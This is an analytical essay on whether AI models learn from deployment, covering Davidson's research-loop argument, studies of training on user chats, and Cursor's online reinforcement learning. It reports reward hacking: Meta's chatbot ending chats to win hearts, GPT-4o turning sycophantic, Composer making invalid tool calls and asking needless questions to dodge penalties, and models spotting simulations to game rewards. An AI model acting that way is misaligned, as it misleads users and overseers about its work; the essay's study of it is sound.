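Davidson thinks a method of learning can be broader than the networks it trains, and that many people overlook this when they doubt that anything trained on tidy digital problems could cope with a messy job. He agrees that the networks themselves are narrow. A network trained on chess is no use at Go, and he doesn't expect the network that comes out of the loop to be able to do every job immediately.

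AlphaZero's method produced strong players of both chess and Go, each trained separately. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was developed for text but also works well for images, sound and robot control. A physicist who can't practise medicine could have learned it with the same brain. Davidson's favourite example is human learning as a whole, which evolution shaped for hunting on the savanna and people now use for string theory.

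These examples support a weaker claim than the one Davidson needs, which is that sample efficiency transfers to new domains along with the method. Chess and Go are both board games that a computer can simulate perfectly. The Transformer did spread to robots, but robots still need enormous numbers of demonstrations. Human learning is much better evidence, because people can learn string theory from textbooks. However, one could object that people wrote the textbooks, and designed most jobs, to suit human learners. Human learning also evolved on the savanna, which was much messier than a set of coding exercises.

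Davidson replies that AI companies are far better placed than evolution, which did not select for skill at algebra. Researchers could develop a learning method on coding and mathematics, then test how quickly it learns *World of Warcraft*, specialist accounting software and a complicated government IT system. They would add a few real-world tasks and keep changing the method until it transferred well. This seems a sensible test, and it partly answers Reed's complaint that a data centre has no varied set of real problems on which to compare learning methods. It is less reassuring for work whose results take months to appear, because researchers couldn't run many rounds of the test.

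He sees several ways to get such a learner:

- Researchers could improve the algorithms that train a network from scratch, although he isn't sure how much more sample-efficient these have become so far.
- They could improve in-context learning, probably by letting a model build up a store of internal "thoughts" as it works, where today it relies on words.
- A model could turn a little real data into a lot of useful practice.
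- Researchers could search for something quite unlike current deep learning.

Davidson expects some combination to work. The human brain is proof that efficient learning is possible, but we can't infer from it how long the search will take.

### Why AI research is a special case

An AI company already does AI research in-house, whereas a company that wants to automate hospital scheduling needs access to a hospital. Davidson expects the AI company's researchers to keep writing demonstrations and designing tests until fairly deep into the loop, when AI no longer needs their help. He also denies that faster research would require ever more data, since researchers can reuse the same data across experiments. The aim of the loop is to get the same ability from less data and compute.

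Davidson concedes much more about the phase before the loop, which he says hasn't been his focus. Data shortages might significantly delay the automation of AI research. Models have plenty of code to learn from but far less material that demonstrates research taste, the sense of which experiments are worth running. If RL keeps generalising poorly, companies may have to construct training data for most parts of a researcher's job, by recording screens or building one environment after another. Davidson is confident that spending will overcome such obstacles, and told Transformer that "the market economy will find a way."

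This concession leaves a large gap in the case for research coming first, because most of the essay is about what happens after AI has matched human researchers. If that takes another ten years, AI will be working in the economy during that time, and Patel's pooled learners could arrive before the loop starts.

### Two slowdowns

Davidson accepts that data would slow the loop in two ways. One is that better data would become harder to get. Filtering and paid experts bring the data closer to the best that people can produce, but an AI that is better than any expert has little to gain from more of it. It would have to create better examples itself, for instance by thinking about a problem for a very long time and then training its successor to reach the answer directly. That uses a lot of scarce compute. Davidson still doesn't expect progress to stop, because setting a hard problem and checking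 the answer is easier than solving it.

How much this matters depends on how much of past progress came from better data. In a small-scale experiment published by the Dwarkesh Podcast, data accounted for more of the efficiency gains in pretraining than changes to the models did, though Ryan Greenblatt points out there that automated researchers could speed up work on data too.

Davidson calls the other slowdown a "paradigm tax". Today's models understand the Transformer because they have read millions of posts, tutorials and pieces of code that discuss or use it. If AI invents a replacement, nobody will have written about it yet. The AI could write up its own discovery, but a handful of papers won't do much for a learner that needs thousands of examples, and models often learn less from AI-written text than from human text. So AI might match people on existing techniques but fall behind them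 on the ones it invents. Companies could address this by generating huge amounts of practice with each new technique, or by making the models better learners.

Davidson would be surprised if these slowdowns made the loop take more than twice as long. He also thinks each step would still be quicker than the one before, because the slowdowns are about the same every time. The twofold figure is a judgement, and he doesn't derive it in the essay. The slowdowns are also greatest for an AI that learns inefficiently and has to work with unfamiliar ideas, as an AI trying to invent an efficient learner would.

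A reader commenting on the newsletter version of the Forethought essay makes a similar point. Research taste goes out of date as a field moves, so researchers have to keep updating it from only a few examples. The commenter therefore thinks there is a good chance that a loop can't accelerate until AI has roughly human sample efficiency. Davidson partly anticipates this in his notes. He says that at parity, people would still do the parts of research for which there is very little data, and that AIs without any people would barely manage, with constant checking and a lot of computation. Human help would work for a while, but if AI speeds up everything else, the few people with good taste will soon get more requests than they can handle.

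### Could a poor learner invent a better one?

Kokotajlo, of *AI 2027*, has a simpler argument for expecting AI that learns flexibly on the job soon. In his reply to Patel's June essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he allowed that this might feel like an invention for 2032. But he expected AI to outdo the best human programmers in about early 2028, speeding up research so much that the invention would arrive later that year. A comment under *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, apparently his, is a little more cautious. It says that continual learning might still need 5 to 15 years, but that this could shrink to between one and three once AI automates basically all coding and is pretty good at interpreting experiments.

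That requires research to go about five times as fast. Davidson's threefold speed-up at parity would turn 5 to 15 years into roughly 2 to 5, or less if research kept accelerating. Both calculations assume that the remaining work is the kind AI speeds up. Suppose researchers spend half their time writing code and running experiments, and half working out what to try. Even if AI made the coding and experiments instant, 15 years would only shrink to 7.5. Reed expects the ideas to be the hard part, and told Transformer that new paradigms are "precisely the kind of thing" that even a very good automated researcher will be worse at.

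Patel rejects the plan in his December essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). People have struggled for most of a century to work out how to build a mind that learns as they do. He finds it very hard to believe that an AI without a child's basic ability to learn will solve the problem, however many copies of it there are.

Inventors don't generally need to have the ability they are trying to create. People who can't fly built aeroplanes, for example. Sample efficiency is also fairly easy to measure, since a company can give several learning methods the same small dataset and see which learns most. In his comment on the June essay, Greenblatt expected AI to fully automate AI research before it could learn on the job as efficiently as the best people. He expected it to make up for slow learning with large numbers of RL environments, a lot of compute, and the ability to share what is learned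 in one training run with every copy.

Patel's objection is much stronger if we think of research as a job that people learn by doing. A researcher runs an expensive experiment, gets a strange result, and becomes slightly better at the work. An AI that needed a thousand strange results to learn the same lesson could probably manage if each took a minute on a single chip, but would struggle if each took a week on a large cluster. So an AI could make up for learning poorly by running many small experiments, and the objection is strongest where a new method must be shown to work at full scale.

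Patel's second argument is that automating a top AI researcher doesn't require teaching a model to make PowerPoint slides, so the money AI companies spend on such training suggests they expect their models to keep generalising poorly. This argument is weaker, because companies also have a commercial reason to do the training: customers will pay for slides. Patel more or less makes this point himself in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), where he explains that companies can train very wastefully and still profit by spreading the cost over billions of sessions. By then he was also treating the main question as open. He complained that some people dismiss the idea that AI could speed up AI research, while others "just assume that God pops out the other end."

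### Amodei's case for the existing methods

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, doubts that AI needs a new way of learning. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, a February 2026 conversation with Patel, he compares RL to pretraining. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow collection of literary text, and it didn't generalise well to other kinds of writing. GPT-2 learned from a broad scrape of the web and began to do things nobody had trained it for, such as continuing the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices, though not very well. Amodei thinks RL is going the same way, from mathematics competitions to code and then to many other tasks. He says the aim of training in so many environments is to reach the point where skills generalise, so nobody has to cover every skill.

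One weakness of the comparison is that the web already existed when OpenAI needed it, whereas somebody has to build RL environments, often at considerable cost. Amodei said that Anthropic was already seeing substantial generalisation from tasks with automatic checks to tasks without them. He can see results that outsiders can't, but his company sells the models. Seven months later, Davidson was still more doubtful about RL.

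Patel asked why a human-like learner would need so much training to use ordinary office software. Amodei agreed that models need far more data than people do, and called this a puzzle that "probably doesn't matter". He said that people start with brains shaped by evolution while a model starts from random weights, so training covers some of what evolution provides as well as some of what a person learns in a lifetime.

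In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay on data, Patel answers that the human genome holds only about 3 gigabytes, far too little to store what a model with terabytes of weights has learned. He thinks evolution more likely found good settings for learning and a good set of goals to learn from. This is a good reply to Amodei, but it also somewhat supports Davidson. If what evolution found fits into 3 gigabytes, an efficient learning method can be compact, although evolution took a very long time to find it.

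Amodei expects models to learn on the job from the text they can read at once. He thinks broad training and in-context learning may be enough for what he calls "a country of geniuses in a data center", and he gave continual learning a good chance of being solved within a year or two anyway. Patel suggested that coding was unusual because the codebase acts as a written memory. Amodei thought this supported his view, since the model had picked up from reading the codebase what a new employee might need six months to learn.

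The amount of text is large but not absurd. Patel estimates that a person takes in about 2,000 words an hour, or some two million words in six months of eight-hour days. A model that can read a million tokens at once has room for about two months of that, though Patel notes that people report worse performance as the text gets very long. The larger difficulty is that many jobs leave no such record. A nurse who has learned which patients play down their pain, for example, has probably never written it down, whereas a video editor's past cuts are all on file.

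Patel still thinks that notes can't replace practice. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he imagines a saxophone student who plays for one session and writes down what she learned for the next student, who has never touched a saxophone either. However many students took a turn, none would get very far. The comparison seems right for skills that people can't put into words. But a model that has already practised a lot in training is more like a good saxophonist joining a new band, who might do very well with the last player's notes.

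## What models learn from ordinary users' conversations

Chats with ordinary users are among the most plentiful sources of deployment experience. ChatGPT alone had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If models learn a lot from deployment, chat logs are a natural place to look for the effect.

Training on chats could improve a model in three ways that are easy to confuse. The model could give answers that people like better, perhaps because they are shorter or warmer. It could stop making mistakes that users have pointed out. Or it could gain a new ability, such as solving a kind of physics problem it used to get wrong. Reed, Patel and Davidson mostly argue about ability, but most experiments on chats have measured how highly people, or models standing in for them, rate the answers.

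### How a chat becomes a training signal

Very few users rate anything. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of messages from Meta's chatbot received a "Love" reaction (a heart). Users reveal much more in their next messages. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), another Meta paper, used a model to sort users' messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 27% of the messages opened a conversation and 40% made a new request. Another 27% tried again with a correction, clarification or complaint, 5% repeated the request with nothing added, and 1% were praise.

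Developers have to guess what these messages mean. *UPSHIFT* (2026), which adapts a model to an individual user, assumes that users who redirect a model are, on average, trying to get an answer they will like better. But a follow-up may continue the task, or the user may have changed their mind. Abandoned chats are even more ambiguous, because a user who leaves without replying may have got what they needed or given up.

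Sorting the messages automatically adds errors. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 conversations by hand and compared a model's labels with theirs. The model found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged weren't feedback.

With enough labelled examples, a developer can train a reward model, a second model that predicts how a user would react to a reply. Han and colleagues' reward model estimates the probability $p$ that a reply will get a heart. They trained it on a million examples, 10% of them with hearts. Each example adds $-\log p$ to the training loss if the user gave a heart and $-\log(1-p)$ if not, so the loss is lowest when the predictions match what users did. The chatbot then writes four replies to a request, the reward model scores them without a user having to read them, and training makes the highest-scoring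 reply more likely.

### What pleases people

Han and colleagues tried this on live users by comparing a chatbot trained for helpfulness and safety with two versions that also had a smaller or larger reward for predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts. Hearts rose by 9.7% with the smaller reward and by 28% with the larger one, from 1,000 to about 1,280 per million replies. The average helpfulness score fell by 4% and 16%, respectively, and the rate of safety violations on test prompts rose from 11.4% to nearly 13% in both versions.

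The most visible change was a more cheerful tone. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. In a clear case of reward hacking, the chatbot also started saying goodbye too much. Users often give a heart as they finish a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. With the larger reward, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and the chatbot sometimes ended conversations for no reason.

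The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, and Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for tone or style. Their experiment is strong evidence that ratings can change a chatbot's manner, but it didn't include a separate test of knowledge or reasoning.

Liu and colleagues found that requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, apparently because some users thank a model for doing something it should have refused to do. Similarly, Meta's reward model sometimes gave lower scores to proper refusals.

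### The GPT-4o episode

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

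Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings had probably amplified the shift. OpenAI didn't publish an experiment isolating the ratings, so we don't know how much they contributed.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations before release, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users, the small group who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users.

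The A/B test was badly suited to catching this problem because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the training had just rewarded. Reed predicts a similar failure for an isolated research loop, but here the data came from real users. Deployment experience doesn't protect a developer from Goodhart's law if it measures approval.

Wide release did expose the problem quickly, though. OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. It also said it would:

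- test for sycophancy before releases;
- treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release even if the A/B tests look good;
- give more weight to hands-on testing;
- let volunteers try some updates early.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That aim is sensible, but Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals, such as whether users return, can be much harder to predict from a model's replies.

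### Corrections

A typed correction gives a developer much more information than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. To measure how much such corrections help, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in good answers. In one example, they removed the condition from a database command so that it would delete every account instead of only the inactive ones. They then asked models to improve the answers, with or without a simulated user's comment on how to fix the error. Google's Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86% of the errors without the comment and 96% with it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 43% without it and 78% with it.

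They found similar gains on real chats. Gemini's revisions dealt with the user's complaint 70% of the time when it hadn't seen the complaint and 89% when it had. For Qwen, the figures were 26% and 53%. These results are less convincing, because a model that has read a complaint has an obvious advantage when the test is whether it dealt with that complaint. The automatic scoring also agreed poorly with human checkers on these chats (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The experiment didn't train the models, so the next user could run into the same mistake.

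To find out whether user feedback improves later answers, researchers have to train one model with the feedback and another without it. Jin et al. and Liu et al. both had a model rewrite answers that users had been unhappy with, either guided by the user's feedback or from scratch, and then trained small models on the rewrites. Jin et al. had Llama-3.1-8B rewrite its own answers, while Liu et al. had GPT-4o-mini write new answers for weaker models to learn from, so those models also gained by copying a stronger one.

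| Test | Before training | Trained without the feedback | Trained with the feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues: judge imitating real users | 32.5 | 46.3 | 52.0 |
| Jin and colleagues: AlpacaEval 2.0 | 20.9 | 34.7 | 35.2 |
| Jin and colleagues: Arena-Hard | 21.3 | 50.0 | 51.2 |
| Liu and colleagues: MT-Bench | 3.1 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Liu and colleagues: WildBench | −19.0 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

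The rows for Liu and colleagues show results for the model Mistral-7B trained on WildChat conversations. Another model judged the answers in every row, so the scores mostly measure preference.

In Jin and colleagues' experiment, most of the improvement came without the feedback. The feedback accounts for about 6 of the 19.5 points gained when the judge imitated real users, and for about one point or less on the two general tests. The comparison model also learned from real users' requests, so its questions came from deployment. But it isn't clear that the questions models had failed on were especially valuable. Liu and colleagues got better results on WildBench by training on randomly chosen conversations than by training on ones where users had complained.

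Feedback improved results on MT-Bench, which has short questions, but made them much worse on WildBench, whose requests are longer and more complex. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, and that a model trained to guess at unstated wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

Another explanation, from Don-Yehiya and colleagues, is that the judges are at fault. In real chats where Gemini had fixed the problem only when it saw the feedback, they found that a stronger Gemini model, acting as judge, preferred the fixed answer just 34% of the time. Judges seem to miss the errors that models can't fix without help, which would make feedback look less useful than it is. This is a serious problem for every row in the table. Judging errors probably aren't the whole explanation, because the same GPT-4 judge scored the feedback-trained model higher on MT-Bench,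 but the judge may be more biased on harder questions.

Raw feedback also needs a lot of cleaning. Jin and colleagues used reward models to throw out poor rewrites and low-quality examples. Without this step, the gain on their user-based tests was 2.5 points instead of about 23. Much of the benefit therefore depended on the developer already having a good way to tell better answers from worse ones.

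Cleaning conversation data can't recover information the user never had. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had very small models work for simulated users by day and trained them each night on attempts that seemed to have gone well. In one test, the users could see the conversation but not the database that the model was supposed to change. A separate model read their reactions correctly, yet 80% of the attempts selected for training were failures for which the user had thanked the model. That percentage may not hold for large models and real people, but the problem surely will. For example, someone who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together usually can't tell if the answer is right.

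### Evidence of new ability

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, come closer to testing for ability on real chats. Their method relies on the fact that a model can often see what was wrong with a reply once it has read the user's next message. The model goes over the reply again with that message as a hint, and each token gets a score:

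$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

Here $x$ is the conversation before the reply, $y_i$ is the reply's $i$-th token, $y_{<i}$ is the tokens before that one, $o$ is the user's next message, and $\pi$ is the probability the model assigns. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. If a user wants a bare yes or no and complains about getting a full sentence, the extra words get negative scores.

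The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 real conversations chosen because they contained feedback. Its score rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a preference test, and from 83.9 to 85.0 on a test of following instructions exactly. On MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge and reasoning with questions that have known answers, its score rose from 62.5 to 63.3. Training on 14,000 randomly chosen conversations instead produced no gain on MMLU-Pro, with a score of 62.4.

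The difference between preference and ability is clearer in the smaller Qwen3-4B. Its AlpacaEval score rose from 37.9 to 46.1, while its MMLU-Pro score barely changed (58.1 to 58.0) and its score on hard mathematics and coding prompts fell from 9.0 to 7.8. This is not very surprising, because the method mostly teaches a model to do without a hint what it could already do with one. Users sometimes supply new facts, such as that a software library no longer has a function, but few chats will happen to contain the fact needed to answer an exam question.

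Jin and colleagues report a larger gain in reasoning, with average accuracy on four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge rising from 26.5% to 31.8%. However, the users were simulated, because there was no public collection of real people discussing hard reasoning problems with a model. The researchers took 10,000 wrong mathematics solutions in which human annotators had already marked the faulty steps, and generated messages saying which step looked wrong. The result suggests that a model can learn to reason better from being told where its mistakes are, even without being given the right answer. But most users couldn't find the faulty step in a hard proof, and a company can hire people with the skills to find it.

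Neither OpenAI's two accounts nor Meta's two papers estimate how much real chat data has improved a released model's abilities, though OpenAI calls the thumbs signal "often useful". The companies have far more logs than WildChat and much stronger models to train on them, so their private results could be better than the published ones.

The published results fit Patel's December 2025 remark that chatbot usage had done little to reduce competition between AI companies. They are a poor test of Reed's view, because a chat usually ends before anyone finds out whether the advice worked. Programmers often find out within minutes by running the code.

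## Online reinforcement learning in coding assistants

Coding assistants are the clearest test of how much a model can learn from live users, because programmers give them a huge number of short tasks, usually know enough to judge the results, and often react within minutes. The project also shows whether an edit was kept or removed.

Cursor has described in some detail how it learns from users' reactions. It uses *online* RL, in which the company trains a model on what current users do, gives them the updated model, and then trains on their reactions to it. Nearly all the published figures about the method come from Cursor, which sells the product.

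### Learning when to suggest nothing

Cursor first used online RL on Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit. Tab runs whenever the programmer types a character or moves the cursor, and *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports that it handled over 400 million requests a day. If the model is confident enough, the editor displays its prediction, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key.

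Wrong suggestions are distracting, and a better model would only partly solve the problem, because sometimes nothing in the code indicates what the programmer will do next. In those cases, it is best to show nothing. In 2022, GitHub added a small second model to Copilot that calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed no suggestion. Cursor instead wanted to train its Tab model to learn when a suggestion was worth making.

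Jain illustrates this with a simple reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance that the programmer accepts is $p$, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

This is positive only when $p$ is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, while one with a 10% chance loses 0.15, so a model trained to maximise the reward will show the first and withhold the second. Cursor could move the threshold to any value $t$ by setting the reward to $1-t$ for acceptance and $-t$ for rejection. Tab's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and whether the model can go on to suggest edits elsewhere in the code.

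To raise the average reward $J$, Cursor uses a standard result called the policy gradient theorem:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s, \theta) \cdot R(s,a)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $s$ is the state of the programmer's code, $a$ is the model's action, $\pi$ is the probability of that action, and $R$ is the reward. The left side is the direction in which to change the weights, and the right side is an average that Cursor can estimate from its logs. Changing the weights in this direction makes rewarded suggestions more likely and penalised ones less likely.

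The average has to be over the current model's suggestions, so the method needs *on-policy data*, meaning data generated by the version of the model being trained. Suppose programmers keep rejecting Tab's suggestions to rename a variable, and training stops Tab from making them. The new version may suggest something else in the same places, and the old logs contain no reactions to those suggestions, so Cursor has to release the new version to collect them. In 2025, releasing a version of Tab and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

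The on-policy data that deployment generates is a better argument for it than the number of logs, because even a huge archive can't show how people would respond to a model they have never used. A model practising in a simulator also generates on-policy data, but the simulator lacks the real person's reaction.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If they had previously accepted 30 suggestions in every 100, they would now accept about 30 in 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to 49. Tab clearly became less annoying. The accepted suggestions may also have been longer or more useful than before, but these two figures don't show that Tab became better at programming.

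The reward can also be crude. In an open imitation of Tab's loop, RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds, even if a phone call interrupted them. Such accidents should average out with enough data, but long suggestions take longer to read, so the rule may also teach the model to keep suggestions short.

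### Composer's five-hour round

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, does longer jobs than Tab. Jackson and colleagues describe a round of its training as follows:

1. Cursor serves a checkpoint, which is a saved version of the model, to users.
2. Software in the editor records how they respond, and Cursor collects billions of tokens from their sessions.
3. Cursor converts the responses into rewards.
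4. Training adjusts all of the model's weights.
5. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its tests to make sure that nothing has become significantly worse, and releases it if the results are good.

Repeating this process about every five hours keeps all or nearly all of the data on-policy. The rewards are noisy, so each update needs a large batch of sessions. Using older data would make training harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

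Rounds can be this short because Composer's users usually respond within an hour of a suggested edit. Short rounds will be harder to maintain as agents take on longer tasks. For work whose faults appear after three months, the same method would allow about four rounds a year.

In Cursor's A/B test of Composer 1.5, edits survived about 2% more often, complaints fell by about 3%, and latency (the wait for a response) fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't say how many rounds of training this took, so it is hard to judge how quickly the model improved. The shorter wait may also explain some of the drop in complaints.

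### Two ways to avoid a penalty

Composer found at least two ways to hack the live reward. One involved tool calls, the instructions it issues to read files or run commands. Cursor originally left sessions with invalid tool calls out of the training data, so Composer learned to avoid a penalty by making an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad examples.

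In the other, less obvious hack, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it couldn't be penalized there for code it didn't write. For example, suppose an edit earns 1 if the user keeps it and −1 if not, while a question earns 0. Asking then has a higher expected reward than editing whenever the user is less than 50% likely to keep the edit.

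Tab's reward works the same way, but there Cursor wanted making no suggestion to be the safe choice. A programmer loses nothing when Tab makes no suggestion, whereas someone who asks an agent to fix a bug wants it fixed. Composer's reward did nothing to push it back towards editing, and the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

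Jackson and colleagues consider reward hacking a bigger risk with live users than in simulation, because the model can exploit any fault in how Cursor collects and scores the data. But they also think it is harder to get away with, because people trying to get work done will object, whereas a simulation simply gives a cheating model a higher score. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, gives another reason to distrust simulations. He says a model can sometimes tell it is in a fake environment and then tries tricks to get a better reward.

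Users did not prevent either of Composer's hacks, though. Any annoyance at the broken tool calls couldn't affect the reward, because Cursor was discarding those sessions. Live users only help if they notice the fault and the company records their objections and counts them correctly. Programmers are harder to please with flattery than ChatGPT's users were in April 2025, since code that doesn't run is no use to them, but they can miss a security hole in an edit for years.

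### How much of Composer came from its users

The live gains look small beside those from Cursor's other training. In March 2026 it released Composer 2, which it built by further training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* attributes the improvement to additional pretraining, mostly on code, and RL on simulated tasks. These are the percentages of tasks that each model completed when Cursor tested it in its own software:

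| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 |

CursorBench is Cursor's private test, and the other two are public. On CursorBench, Composer 2 scored 25 points higher than Kimi and 17 points higher than Composer 1.5. Surviving edits and completed test tasks are different measures, so we can't tell how much of Composer's ability came from its users. But a change of two or three per cent in users' reactions probably represents less learning than a 17-point gain.

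The base model's contribution to Composer 2's performance seems to vary by test. Moonshot reports 73.0 for Kimi on SWE-bench Multilingual, almost the same as Composer 2's score, so Cursor's training may have added very little on that test. The gap between the two models is widest on CursorBench, which Cursor designed. One explanation is that public tests miss much of what programmers need. The typical CursorBench task requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public tests, and the request is much shorter and vaguer. But Cursor also trained Composer with the same tools it uses in the test, which probably helped.

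GPT-5.4 did slightly better than Composer 2 even on Cursor's own test, but OpenAI also has coding users, so this doesn't show that a company can do without them. *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, comes somewhat closer to showing that. The model it describes trained in tens of thousands of simulated workspaces at a time and scored 79.6% on SWE-bench Verified, against 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. But OpenAI had already stopped reporting results on that test after finding that leading models could reproduce some of the solutions from memory.

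Cursor's next model, Composer 2.5, started from the same Kimi checkpoint as Composer 2, so the base model can't explain any improvement between them. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks, with written hints as well as rewards. When the model made a wrong tool call, for example, the team inserted a note suggesting better ones and used the corrected output to teach the model. Kleine Buening and colleagues used a user's next message similarly, but Cursor's hints didn't have to come from users.

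A company with an unusually good supply of live feedback has relied heavily on simulation, which is fairly strong evidence that live rewards aren't the main source of ability in coding agents today. It is weaker evidence about other jobs, because coding is unusually easy to simulate. Jackson and colleagues make this point about robotics, where building an accurate copy of the environment is much harder.

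Users also influenced Composer 2 without supplying any rewards. Cursor chose its simulated tasks to reflect the most common ways people use the product, and it updates CursorBench as programmers' habits change. How people use the product may be one of the most valuable things a coding company learns from deployment. Learning it doesn't require billions of tokens every five hours, and a good sample of sessions might be enough.

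### What SpaceX bought

SpaceX bought Cursor for $60 billion in August 2026, which might suggest that deployment experience is very valuable. SpaceX had absorbed xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in February. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout*, an agreement in April gave SpaceX the choice of buying Cursor at that price or paying a $10 billion fee. In June, SpaceX chose to buy.

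We can't infer the value of the data from the price, since SpaceX also acquired a popular product, its revenue and a team that knew how to train coding models. Cursor explained the deal mostly in terms of compute. Engadget's *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor* reports that Cursor said it would gain access to "the largest fleet of GPUs in the world". In its post on Composer 2.5, Cursor had already announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceX, using ten times as much total compute. It expected a major leap from that compute and the two companies' combined data and techniques, so it evidently didn't think that learning from its own users would be enough.

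Cursor may soon need a replacement for Kimi as well. UA.News' *Coding platform Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models* relays a report by two US congressional committees that Cursor told them it would explore phasing out open-weight models from China. Training on live feedback can't easily make up for losing Kimi, because it only works if the first checkpoint is good enough that programmers want to use it.

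The purchase also led to a dispute with OpenAI, whose models Cursor offers alongside its own. On 28 August, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* announced that the company would end the contract and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms, citing Musk's admission under oath that xAI had broken them. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) explains that xAI had used OpenAI's outputs to train its own models. Cursor co-founder Michael Truell said that OpenAI served only 5% of Cursor's customers.

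OpenAI extended access when the deadline arrived, so the shutoff never happened, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). SpaceX had by then renamed Cursor to Grok Build, and the tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. The agreement adds stronger protections on how SpaceX can use OpenAI's models and their outputs, but almost no details of these protections are public, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*.

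Rules about training on other companies' model outputs matter because a tool that offers several companies' models can record how each performs on real work. Sessions with an OpenAI model would be off-policy for Composer, so they wouldn't fit into its five-hour loop, but Composer could be trained to imitate them. Because of these rules, a company may own a popular product and still be unable to train on much of the experience its users generate.

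### When the users are AI researchers

In Davidson's research-only loop, an AI company's models would learn from the company's own use of them. Researchers at AI companies already use coding agents to write training code, run experiments and analyse the results.

Cursor builds CursorBench from tasks in its engineers' own sessions. In one of them, an engineer complained that a scoring program reported failure even though its second and third attempts had succeeded. The agent had to compare the code with logs full of irrelevant warnings to find the cause, which was a bug in a separate tool that converts code before it runs. A task like this would be hard to invent. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* adds that developers increasingly leave agents to run long commands, monitor experiments and analyse data.

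The largest AI companies disclose much less. Anthropic allows itself to train on its employees' use of internal models, but neither it nor OpenAI says how much such use has improved its models.

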